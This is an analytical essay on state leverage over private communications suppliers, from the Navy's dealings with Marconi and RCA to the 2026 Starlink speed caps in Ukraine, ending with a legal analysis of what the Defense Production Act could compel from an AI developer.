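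In 1906 the company gave in and offered to sell its equipment. Howeth credits the Navy's firmness, but the Berlin treaty of the same year may also have contributed, since a company that expected to lose the right to refuse messages had less reason to insist on leases. Still, the Navy was the country's largest user of radio, and it had shown that it could do without Marconi. It could also wait, because seven years of mediocre German and American sets did little harm in peacetime, though they might have been a serious handicap in a naval war.

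By buying from companies other than Marconi, the Navy protected itself better than it protected the market. By 1912 American Marconi was the only important radio operating company left in the United States. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, blames both dishonest stock promoters at rival companies and a Congress that had done nothing to keep foreign owners out.

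### Siasconset, September 1914

Two years later the company and the Navy quarrelled over censorship. On 5 August 1914, with Europe at war and the United States neutral, President Wilson forbade radio stations to send or deliver unneutral messages. The Navy put censors in five commercial stations, including Marconi's at Siasconset on Nantucket. According to *Operations and Organization of United States Naval Radio Service During Neutrality Period* (Howeth, 1963), every operating company except American Marconi accepted the rules.

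John Griggs, the company's president and a former U.S. attorney general, protested to Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels that the company served the public and that its messages were as privileged as the mails, according to *The Censorship of Messages* (The Wireless Age, 1914). The company had, however, refused for years to serve people who used other makers' equipment. Griggs still had a serious legal point, because the Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or take over stations only in time of war or "public peril or disaster", and it was debatable whether a European war put the American public in peril.

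On 2 September the British cruiser *Suffolk* radioed the Siasconset station with a message for a private person in New York. According to The Wireless Age (1914), Marconi's own magazine, it asked him to bring supplies and newspapers to a point off Sandy Hook the next morning. The station forwarded the message without consulting the censor. When the Navy asked for an explanation, Griggs replied that the message broke no law of neutrality and that the Navy had no power to close the station.

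The company sued to stop the Navy from interfering. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and the company did not appeal. The Navy closed the Siasconset station that month and kept it closed until 16 January 1915. The government prevailed without any judge ruling that the censorship was lawful. *Marconi Station Closed by U. S* reported that the company moved two operators and all of Siasconset's traffic to its station at South Wellfleet on Cape Cod, so it lost less than a four-month closure suggests.

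According to a newspaper quoted in *U.S. Orders Closing of Honolulu Marconi Station, 1914* (2014), the government ordered Marconi's Honolulu station to close in October, subject to an explanation from the company, after the station reported the presence of the German gunboat *Geier*. Howeth's claim that no commercial company violated neutrality after the first incident is therefore too simple. Both incidents favoured Britain, where American Marconi's parent company was based. They must have strengthened the Navy's suspicion of the company, even if its operators were merely careless.

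The Navy went further with German-built stations. It took over and ran Tuckerton, New Jersey, in 1914 and Sayville, New York, in July 1915, while the United States was still neutral. Germany's cables had been cut, so these stations carried diplomatic and business traffic that had few other routes. At Tuckerton, the German company's staff maintained the equipment while naval censors approved every message. The station sent 13,789 paid messages in its first eight months and made a profit of nearly $39,000.

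### The Navy takes the stations, and Congress refuses a monopoly

Daniels wanted permanent control. In December 1916 he asked Congress to buy every commercial station in the country within two years and to license no new ones. His main technical argument was that a single operator could prevent interference. He also wanted the stations in government hands before any hint of war.

Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, led the opposition. He complained that the accompanying bill would let government stations compete for private traffic and set their own rates while officials fixed the company's. According to Howeth, Nally ignored a clause limiting foreign ownership because he did not want to reveal how much of the company foreigners owned. During the war, a government shipping agency asked American Marconi for an affidavit that Americans held more than half of the company's stock,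 and it could not provide one.

The declaration of war interrupted the argument, and on 7 April 1917 the Navy used its existing powers to take control of all the country's radio stations, sixteen months before the Post Office took over the telegraphs. Officials then used the emergency to make the Navy's control permanent. The Navy bought the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, a Californian firm whose arc transmitters were the main American-owned technology for long-distance radio. The Navy also bought American Marconi's coastal stations and persuaded the shipping agency to buy the radio sets on American seagoing vessels.

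On 4 December 1918, more than three weeks after the armistice, the US government announced that the Navy had bought all but four of American Marconi's stations, according to *Marconi Wireless* (1918) in New Zealand's Evening Post. The other four were high-power stations for ocean traffic. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the Navy gained 53 stations from the Marconi and Federal purchases, which raised its total from 58 to 111.

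Hearings on Daniels' bill opened eight days after the announcement. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania told Daniels that he had "utilized the government's money" to buy a system that the committee had declined to buy. Radio amateurs and the Marconi company campaigned against the bill, and the Republicans had just won both houses. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on 16 January 1919.

Daniels had assumed that Congress would not undo his purchases, and he was partly right. Private owners got their remaining stations back on 1 March 1920, but the Navy kept most of the coastal ones. Congress had to let the Navy carry commercial messages wherever private service was inadequate. However, Daniels could not get a law to stop Marconi from building new stations.

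### General Electric's alternator

The British Marconi company meanwhile tried to buy the best long-distance transmitter then available, General Electric's Alexanderson alternator. This large rotating machine produced a steady radio wave, whereas older transmitters used sparks to produce bursts. Marconi wanted exclusive use of the alternator and offered $3,048,000 for 24 of them. General Electric preferred a royalty, so Marconi offered another $1 million towards development costs.

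Stanford Hooper, who was in charge of the Navy's radio equipment, heard of the talks and warned Daniels. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the Navy stopped the sale. On 4 April 1919 Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary, asked General Electric to confer with the department before reaching any agreement. Hooper and Admiral William Bullard, the director of naval communications, met the company's directors in New York on 7 and 8 April. They argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly of world communications.

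Bullard also told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Howeth found no record of Bullard's instructions, and both Bullard and Wilson had died before anyone examined the president's part in 1929. Wilson's doctor did recall being asked to remind him of an important message for Young about American rights in radio.

The Navy had no evident legal power to forbid the sale and did not threaten to do so. General Electric's directors voted to break off the talks anyway. Howeth attributes this to patriotism, but the company had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and now had no customer for it. Within days Young was in Washington asking what to do with the alternator.

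The Navy suggested that General Electric set up its own international radio service. Together they drafted a charter under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly of long-distance radio. Daniels objected that the charter seemed to create a monopoly, and refused to sign it without consulting the cabinet and Congress. He still wanted public ownership but doubted that Congress would ever agree. General Electric went ahead without him.

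Nally sailed to London with a General Electric lawyer to buy out the British owners. The parent company was reluctant to sell, but feared that Congress might ban foreign control of American stations. It sold 364,826 shares in American Marconi on 5 September 1919. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October and took over American Marconi's business the next month, including its high-power stations, patents and staff. Nally became RCA's president.

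RCA's founding articles gave the government three assurances:

- Every director and officer had to be an American citizen.
- Foreigners could hold and vote no more than 20 per cent of the stock.
- The directors could allow the government to take part in running the company.

The board used the last provision to invite Wilson to nominate a senior naval officer, who would present the government's views at meetings. Bullard took the seat in January 1920. The seat gave the government access but not control, since the board had offered it at its own discretion. In wartime the government could still rely on the Radio Act of 1912. RCA's articles mainly protected the government against a foreign owner's peacetime decisions, such as which countries to connect and whose equipment to use.

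### What the favoured company cost

RCA soon had a nearly complete American monopoly on long-distance radio. In 1920 Westinghouse, General Electric's rival, bought into a competing company and sent its president to Europe to arrange traffic. He found that Young had already secured most of the transatlantic business through agreements with foreign operators. A station in New Jersey was useless if nobody abroad would exchange messages with it. Westinghouse joined RCA in June 1921.

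Daniels had also weakened another competitor. While he was deciding on the charter, he promised General Electric that the government would not let the Federal Telegraph Company build arc transmitters for commercial use. By then the government had bought Federal's patents with public money, so it was holding back its own American substitute for the alternator.

Shipowners and smaller radio companies were the most obviously harmed. Radio sets increasingly depended on the three-element vacuum tube, but so many firms held patents on its parts that none could legally make it alone. In January 1920 the Navy asked General Electric and AT&T to settle their differences so that the public could buy tubes, and they solved the problem that July by pooling their patents. But RCA, which sold the tubes, then refused to supply competing operators, and it supplied shipowners only if they rented or bought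 its equipment or paid for its maintenance service.

Hooper was dismayed, and wrote to Young in January 1921 that Sarnoff and other RCA managers had gone back to the "same old Marconi idea" of using a monopoly on ships' equipment to support a chain of coastal stations. RCA's managers were largely the same people who had managed Marconi's American company. RCA had also declined to exchange patent licences with the Navy, and its staff had begun telling the Navy what details it could have in its equipment.

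RCA agreed in 1922 to supply its competitors, subject to royalties and limits on use. It had less success controlling home receivers. Americans bought 100,000 in 1922 and 550,000 the next year, many from firms that ignored RCA's patents or did not know about them. RCA sued, and Congress ordered an investigation. Howeth thinks RCA's conduct cost shareholders and the public millions of dollars, but offers no calculation.

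Some of this harm was avoidable. The Navy wanted American owners, and the limits on foreign directors and shareholders would have secured them without giving the company an exclusive position in long-distance traffic or tubes. Hooper had told Nally early in the war that American Marconi should free itself from British control. The unsigned charter might also have done better, since Howeth says it envisaged a company that would license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers. Daniels left it unsigned and got something close to the monopoly he had feared, with no duty to license.

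RCA improved American security by giving the United States its own radio links with Europe and Japan, which no foreign parent company could close. The benefit is easy to overstate, because the Navy had already shown that it could buy from Marconi's rivals, and it owned the arc patents and most of the coastal stations. RCA began licensing other manufacturers on fair terms in 1927, when short-wave transmitters were already making the alternator obsolete.

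## Does paying for a satellite service secure it? Inmarsat to Starshield

In 1976, when most ships still depended on short-wave radio, governments agreed to create Inmarsat, an intergovernmental organization that would connect ships by satellite. Its founding treaty required it to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes". This suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which both joined, because neither wanted to help pay for the other's naval communications.

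The treaty did not define "peaceful". A strict reading would have kept every warship off the system. American officials had long argued that in space law the word meant only "non-aggressive". Inmarsat's lawyers came to accept use by navies outside armed conflict and by forces acting under United Nations authority. American and allied forces used Inmarsat terminals in the 1991 war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, which the Security Council had authorized. Inmarsat could identify the terminal that placed a call, but it could not easily tell an order to attack from a request for fuel, so it had to trust military customers to follow the rule. Its members turned it into a private company in 1999, and the US government became one of its largest customers.

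### The contract that saved Iridium

A year later the Pentagon rescued a satellite network. Iridium, a company backed by the electronics maker Motorola, had spent about $5 billion on 66 satellites that let a handheld phone work anywhere on Earth. It began service in November 1998, found far too few customers and filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Motorola was preparing to steer the satellites into the atmosphere to burn up when a group of investors offered $25 million for the system. In December 2000 the Pentagon made the purchase viable by paying $72 million for two years of unlimited airtime for 20,000 government users. Options in the contract could extend it to 2007 and raise its value to $252 million.

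That comes to $150 a month for each user. The Pentagon could get that price and fix it for years because the new owners had almost no other revenue. The Pentagon also had its own ground station in Hawaii, where its calls entered the military network without passing through a commercial station. Iridium's owners still operated the satellites and could have cut the service, but they would have lost their main customer.

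SpaceX is in a much stronger position because it sells Starlink to millions of civilians. SpaceX had the advantage in the reported hold-up over its prices during the 2026 operations against Iran, whereas the buyer had the advantage in 2000.

### From donated terminals to a Pentagon contract

Starlink reached Ukraine within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, after Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, publicly asked Musk for it. SpaceX donated some of the equipment and service, and Poland, the US aid agency and private donors paid for much of the rest. Ukraine's army had no single contract that defined where it could use the network. CNN later reported that in September 2022 SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the bill, which the company put at nearly $400 million for the next year. Musk publicly dropped the request after an outcry.

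The refusal at Sevastopol, the Russian fleet's base in Crimea, dates from this period. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, wrote in 2023 that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukraine's naval drones approached. Within days of the first published extract, Isaacson said he had misunderstood Musk, who now told him that the coverage had never been on and that the Ukrainians had not known this. The correction depends on Musk's word, and SpaceX has not published network records that would confirm it. Musk also said that American sanctions barred the service in Crimea without government approval, which would make the US government partly responsible for the limit.

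Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Soldiers lost contact with one another, reconnaissance drones stopped sending pictures, and artillery crews struggled to aim. A Ukrainian official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled. Ukraine took Beryslav in November 2022, so the reported cut delayed the advance but did not prevent it.

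A SpaceX spokesperson called the Reuters report inaccurate. The sources were anonymous, but their account is specific enough that SpaceX could disprove it with its own logs if it is wrong. If the account is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were using in battle, which he denies having done at Sevastopol.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide service in Ukraine, but did not publish the terms. An expansion reported in December 2024 raised the number of Ukrainian terminals on Starshield from 500 to 3,000. That was a small share of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, which the country put at roughly 50,000 a few months later, according to Techdirt's *Germany, Ukraine Start Ramping Up Use Of European Starlink Alternative* (2025).

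The Pentagon bought Starshield partly to avoid a repeat of the Crimea incident. Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, two Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Musk in November 2026 that the military had wanted more reliable communications under government control (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). Musk had promised in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with policy there. That promise does not rule out a speed cap, which would leave the terminals on.

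### The approved list, and a request to strike Russia

Ukraine gained a great deal from SpaceX's cooperation in February 2026. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals and begun fitting them to attack drones. Ukraine's government drew up a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the others. SpaceX also capped the speed at which ordinary terminals worked, so that a drone carrying one would lose its link in flight.

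Malay Mail (2026) reported that experts thought the loss of Starlink had probably disrupted Russian tactical command and restricted Russia's attacks. Russia fell back on its five Yamal satellites, which orbit much higher and need larger antennas. Supercluster, a space news site, cites reports that Russian soldiers complained about the replacement terminals.

The Ukrainian government decided which terminals belonged on the list, but SpaceX ran the software that enforced it and could use that software to limit Ukraine's own drones.

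That summer Ukraine wanted to use Starlink inside Russia, and by early August it was seeking Trump's help to get permission (Mascaro, Madhani and Binkley, 2026, *Moscow views SpaceX's Starlink as a grave threat*). According to the Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026), Ukraine was running short of the Patriot interceptors it needed against ballistic missiles and hoped to destroy the launchers with drones up to 200 km inside Russia. The plan required Musk's approval, and Fedorov, the official with a direct line to him, had just lost his job as defence minister. Three years after the Pentagon began paying for the service, Ukraine was petitioning both the president and the company's owner, which suggests that it did not know whose consent would be enough.

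### The speed caps of October and November 2026

By October, relations between Kyiv and Washington were poor. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and son-in-law Jared Kushner met Ukrainian officials in Miami on 9 October and complained about the strikes on Russian refineries, which Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. They also defended a deal under which Russia would supply more than 2.25 million barrels of diesel to American and world markets. Zelenskyy called the deal weak, and Trump called for his removal. American officials privately threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, and a few days later the drones lost their links.

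The limit changed during the first two days. Some units lost their connection at just over 70 km/h on the first night. Ukrainian tests on 14 October found a limit of about 101 km/h (63 mph), while SpaceX reportedly acknowledged one of 161 km/h (100 mph). Nine senators from both parties gave these figures in a letter to the Pentagon's inspector general, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector General Investigation* (2026). The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, connections had improved at speeds up to 160 km/h by that Wednesday, but the formal limit remained.

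The 160 km/h limit was workable for ground vehicles but too low for interceptor drones. A pilot steers an interceptor by watching its video, which must travel by satellite once the drone is out of ground radio range. An interceptor that stays under the limit keeps its video link but is too slow to catch even a propeller-driven Shahed, which cruises at about 180 km/h. Russia uses these Iranian-designed attack drones in large numbers, and the jet-powered version is more than twice as fast.

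Nobody has measured how many drones got through as a result. Shaheen and Coons wrote that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks during the October restrictions, but their footnote cites a newspaper count of 2,300 drones and 1,600 bombs in one week. Interceptor drones are not built to stop bombs, so the figure shows how heavy the bombardment was, not how much harm the cap did. The nine senators also described Americans in Ukraine who could not reach their bunkers during air raids. They linked this to reported faults in intelligence-sharing and warning systems, but acknowledged that the cause was unclear.

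Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026) reported that on 23 October Ukrainian defence officials were still contradicting Trump's claim that the limits had been lifted. The next day the defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said monitoring showed stable connections on objects moving faster than 250 miles (400 km) an hour, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says it regained full use of Starlink* (2026).

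The relief lasted about two weeks. YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units recorded the cap again on 9 November and confirmed it in daily tests. This time the limit applied over the front line and Russian-occupied territory but not over land that Ukraine held. Crews could still chase a drone at full speed near their own cities, but they had lost the chance to stop it earlier. Zelenskyy said that many of the drones striking electricity substations had got through because of the cap.

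He told the BBC on 26 November that Ukraine was intercepting about 70 per cent of Russia's fastest drones. Without a matching figure for late October, when the links worked, this is not enough to measure the harm the cap did. Ukrainian officials have published no estimate of the deaths or damage the cap caused.

Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said in Brussels on 2 December that he had checked Starlink the night before and it was working as intended. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the same day that some speed limits remained, the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс reported in *В Украине сохраняются ограничения на Starlink, заявил Сибига*. Both statements could be true if whoever controls the service intended the limits.

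### Who gave the order?

American officials, SpaceX and Musk gave contradictory accounts. Shaheen and Coons collected several in their letter. Others come from Reuters, YAC News, UNN's *Ukraine does not have access to Starshield* (2026) and Militarnyi's *Rubio* (2026).

| Date | Speaker | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Musk | The US military, and ultimately the president, decide Starshield's limits |
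| 15 October | Two US officials and a Western official | The order came from inside the White House |
| 15 October | A senior US official | The president never made such a request |
| Reported 18 October | Rubio | Nobody in the White House ordered a slowdown, and Ukraine has no access to Starshield |
| Reported 20 October | Hegseth | SpaceX could impose limits under its terms of service |
| Reported 21 October | Rubio | Access to Starlink is up to SpaceX |
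| 24 October | Musk | SpaceX enforced its terms |
| 13 November | SpaceX, as Zelenskyy reported it | There are no restrictions, and the problem is technical |
| 18 November | Musk | The US government sets Starshield's limits |
| 2 December | Rubio | Starshield is not operating in Ukraine because its contracts are not final |

The Reuters sources said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed. They did not say who in the White House had sent it or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official separately said that after two days of phone calls, Kyiv was told it was a White House decision. The quarrel over refineries would be a motive. The first denial covered only the president, and the White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether another official might have made the request. Rubio's denial a few days later covered everyone in the White House.

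According to YAC News, The Wall Street Journal found that Musk personally ordered the restrictions and that Trump later called to ask him to lift them. Musk linked the restrictions to a risk that Russia would destroy Starlink satellites, which would be his own reason for them. In a letter dated 23 October and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a group of House members also wrote that Musk had reportedly authorized the restrictions. Their footnote for that claim leads to the Reuters story about a White House order, so the letter adds no independent evidence.

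These two accounts could both be true. Somebody in the White House could have asked for a slowdown, the Pentagon could have passed the request on, and Musk could have given the instruction to his engineers. Trump might then have asked Musk to reverse a slowdown that Trump had not personally requested. If so, Rubio's denial would be false and Musk would have described only part of what happened. This remains a guess until someone publishes the messages.

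A technical fault is a poor explanation for October, since Musk said that SpaceX had enforced its terms. It also seems unlikely for November, because the cap was a round 100 miles an hour and followed the front line, which suggests that someone chose it. An error in SpaceX's list of exempt accounts could still have applied a rule meant for Russian drones to Ukrainian ones. But such an error should take hours to correct once the customer has reported it, and Zelenskyy was still complaining more than two weeks later.

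### Two things called Starshield

Some of the confusion arises because the name Starshield covers two different things. The Pentagon has bought dedicated Starshield satellites, including some that carry communications for missile warning and a constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy satellite agency. But the Starshield service in Ukraine runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, drew this distinction in a letter to Musk. He wrote that the US government buys the service under a contract, and that SpaceX is not entitled to change the service on its own just because it uses the commercial network.

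Musk's claim that the government owns and controls Starshield is therefore true of the dedicated satellites but doubtful for the service that failed, because SpaceX owns the network that carried it and can alter the settings.

Rubio may also have meant a new system or a new permission. That would explain why he said in October that Ukraine had asked for Starshield to strike deep inside Russia and did not have it, and why he described unfinished defence contracts in December. Neither remark fits the service that the Pentagon had been buying for thousands of Ukrainian terminals since 2024.

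If Ukraine's drones were flying on commercial Starlink, as Rubio's version implies, SpaceX would have a better legal case. Its 2022 commercial terms described the service as not designed or intended for use in offensive or defensive weapons, so a customer on those terms would have little basis for complaining that an interceptor had lost its link. The nine senators, however, wrote that Ukraine's previous arrangement had allowed unlimited speed and that the US Space Force administered at least some of the contracts.

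### What the contract changed

In 2022 Musk refused the request for Starlink coverage at Sevastopol and said so openly, so Ukraine knew whom to ask. Under the contract, the Pentagon can presumably also tell SpaceX to provide less service than it has paid for, and the president can instruct the Pentagon to do so. SpaceX still physically controls the network and, if Hegseth was right, also has a contractual power to restrict the service. If service were limited, SpaceX and the Pentagon could each blame the other.

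A contract normally makes it easier to hold a supplier to account, because the buyer can withhold payment or sue. But a buyer will do so only if it objects to what the supplier did. If the White House asked for the cap, SpaceX did what its customer wanted and broke no promise. If SpaceX acted alone, the Pentagon had grounds for complaint, but Hegseth publicly defended the company instead.

By Himes's description, the contract was between the US government and SpaceX, so Ukraine could not bring a claim of its own. Ukraine's top diplomat in Washington told Raufoglu that neither the Pentagon nor SpaceX had explained the October limits (*Ukraine Still Awaiting US Answers On Starlink Restrictions As Lawmakers Demand Probe*). In mid-November the Ukrainian embassy was waiting for an explanation of the new limits.

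The contract did give members of Congress a basis for seeking answers, because they oversee Pentagon spending. The nine senators asked the inspector general whether any American official had approved the disruption or known of it in advance. Four senators separately asked SpaceX for records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Seek SpaceX Records on Reported Ukraine Satellite Limits* (2026). Shaheen and Coons then told Musk to preserve contracts, network logs, configuration changes and messages from 1 September onwards. They gave him until 30 November to confirm he had done so and to name whoever was responsible for each decision.

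These requests had produced little by late November. Himes's staff had asked for a briefing several times and received no substantive response. As the senior minority-party members of their committees, he and Shaheen could not normally issue subpoenas by themselves. Himes threatened to stop supporting money for SpaceX's projects, but the money he named was for systems that the government would own. Cutting it would punish SpaceX but also keep the armed forces on the commercial network, where the trouble had started.

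The Space Force set up a reserve programme after the 2022 dispute to guarantee access to commercial satellite services in wartime. According to YAC News, by late November 2026 the programme had signed up only companies that monitor objects in space, and no communications providers.

The contract did help Ukraine in other ways. The Pentagon paid for the service, and until October some of Ukraine's fast-moving drones could use it without a speed limit. The contract also gave Ukraine allies in Washington with a reason to intervene. Nobody there had intervened over Sevastopol in 2022, but the October limits lasted about eleven days, and if the Wall Street Journal's account is right, a call from the president helped to end them.

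The same connection meant that a quarrel about refineries and diesel could now put Ukraine's air defence at risk. Utrata's point that a client state may only be able to plead still applies. The contract gave Ukraine more people to plead with, but it probably also increased the number who could refuse.

The unfinished contracts that Rubio mentioned could settle some of this. The documents that Shaheen and Coons want to see would cover speed limits, permitted uses, coverage by area, suspension, notice, and who may modify the service. If the new contract named the officials who could order a limit and required them to record each order, Ukraine would at least know which officials to contact. It would gain a right to the service only if the United States agreed to let Ukraine enforce the terms, and a government that had just used the service as leverage would have little reason to agree.

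### Substitutes and their dates

Ukraine was finding workarounds for Starlink by the start of December, and other militaries were looking for alternatives (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*). Most of the systems that might replace Starlink were years away or had no public date.

| System | Builder | Date | Difficulty for Ukraine |
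|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | Eutelsat, a French operator | In use, with more terminals planned in 2025 | Far fewer satellites and terminals than Starlink |
| GOVSATCOM | EU, pooling governments' satellites | First June 2025, now perhaps 2027 | Shares existing capacity |
| IRIS² | EU | Launches from 2029 | Too late for the present fighting |
| Joint network | Ukraine and a European country | None announced | No partner or design made public |
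| National satellites | Ukraine | None announced | Must buy satellites abroad and develop a launcher |

OneWeb is the only one of these that was carrying a large amount of Ukrainian traffic. Germany was paying for Ukraine to use it by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise*. Eutelsat's chief executive then hoped to have 5,000 to 10,000 terminals there, possibly within weeks. Even 10,000 would have been a fifth of the number of Starlink terminals Ukraine had. OneWeb's satellites also orbit at about 1,200 km, roughly twice as high as most of Starlink's.

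A replacement for Starlink must also be quick to move. In *Why Finding A Backup To Starlink In Ukraine Is So Difficult*, Reim quotes Ulf Sandberg, who runs a satellite communications firm, as saying that Russian forces needed an hour and a half to find an antenna and open fire in 2022, and apparently need about four minutes now. A dish that takes ten minutes to set up and pack away could not survive near the front, however good its connection. For interceptors, the replacement must also be small enough to fly and able to hold a link at several hundred kilometres an hour.

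European officials have sometimes promised more than they could deliver. In April 2025 a French member of the European Parliament told Euronews (2025) that if Starlink cut its signal, GOVSATCOM could make up for the loss in Ukraine from June. The date now under discussion for Ukraine's access is 2027. That month Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, told reporters that solutions existed for "unexpected developments" but would not describe them. Eighteen months later such a development slowed Ukraine's drones, and they stayed slow until SpaceX restored their speed.

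Ukraine's own plans are at an earlier stage. Its armed forces announced a Space Policy Directorate in 2025 to develop a national satellite communications system (Lapaiev, 2025, *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System*). heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* reports that Ukraine intends to buy satellites abroad and launch them on Ukrainian rockets dropped from aircraft, because Russia could easily hit a launch pad. Ukraine has made two test launches from about 8,000 metres, and one rocket reached space. Reaching orbit is much harder, since a satellite must also travel sideways at nearly 8 km a second to stay up. Starlink's coverage depends on thousands of satellites.

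Zelenskyy announced the joint project with an unnamed European country in August 2026. He said Russia was building its own equivalent with China and expected to finish it by December 2026. That date looks optimistic for a network the size of SpaceX's, which took years to launch. But Russia could do considerable damage with a smaller network that covered only the front, for part of each day.

A European network would also leave Ukraine under foreign control, because another government could restrict it. Ukraine would be better protected with two networks that have different home states, since it would lose service only if Washington and a European government both refused it at the same time. It would have to fit its drones with terminals for both networks and keep paying for the second while the first was working.

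## What can a government compel from an AI developer today?

Ukraine could only ask SpaceX to restore its satellite links. The United States, where both SpaceX and Anthropic are based, can also give them orders under laws that Congress wrote with steel, telegraphs and radio in mind. Those laws probably let the government make an AI developer keep selling what it already sells, but they give it much less power to make the developer build something new.

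A state in a dispute with a developer might want any of four things:

- Existing weights: a copy of the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, to run as the state likes.
- Continued service: the developer and its cloud provider keep a model available.
- Removal of a refusal: someone takes out a limit, which may be a contract clause, a filter around the model or a habit trained into the weights.
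- New training: the developer's own staff make a model to the state's specification.

### Priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and Title I contains its powers of compulsion. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis by a University of Minnesota law professor, divides these powers into two kinds. The first, the priority order, requires a company to fill the government's order before anyone else's. Agencies use these orders regularly, including for software, and the Pentagon could almost certainly use one to get ordinary access to Claude ahead of other customers.

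Under the rest of Title I, the president can also require any capable company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence needs. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War. It has seldom used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how broadly judges would interpret it.

An unwilling developer would probably first invoke the Act's regulations. They let a company reject a government order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. That exception weakens the protection considerably, because the Commerce Department answers to the same president as the agency placing the order.

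Officials and lawyers disagree about whether the Act itself lets the government force a company to make a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security both think it does. Baker disagrees, because he thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court had recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on the similar ground that an agency needs clear words from Congress to claim a vast power.

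### What Hegseth could have ordered in February

When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act on 24 February, the legal position depended on what he would order. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the aim as making the company give up its guardrails. That could mean deleting two contract clauses or changing the model.

The government has a decent case for deleting the clauses. The two bans were purely contractual, so it would argue that Claude without them is the same model with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of the service, and that it doesn't offer Claude without them to anyone. Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government, because the allocation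 power lets the president set conditions.

An order to retrain a model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item. Against that, Rozenshtein cites the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because it would have given the government a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI was relying on a much weaker law, a procedural statute for filling gaps, so the comparison is better evidence that judges are reluctant to compel such work than of how a court would rule under the Act.

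Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question that courts have not settled. If a developer's choices about what its model will say are editorial choices, an order to reverse them might compel speech. The administration that threatened to force retraining had promised deregulation, but Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, thought the threat alone was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

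Bullock expected Anthropic to obey any formal order under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. Wilfully disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that Bloomberg Government valued at $380 billion, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a judge to enforce the order.

No court had to decide any of this. Rozenshtein had pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win a lawsuit if the threat changed Anthropic's behaviour, but Amodei refused two days later. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply-chain designation.

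### A law close to expiry

The Act is temporary, and Congress has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A stopgap funding law that Trump signed at the start of September moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The clause extending it is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

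A lapse would take away the government's simplest power over a developer. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones during a lapse, although they can arguably place new orders under contracts that are already rated.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president can now use Title I whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he could use it only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president can declare a national emergency by himself, which weakens the limit, but he would still have to connect his order to that emergency, which would be awkward in a contract dispute with one supplier.

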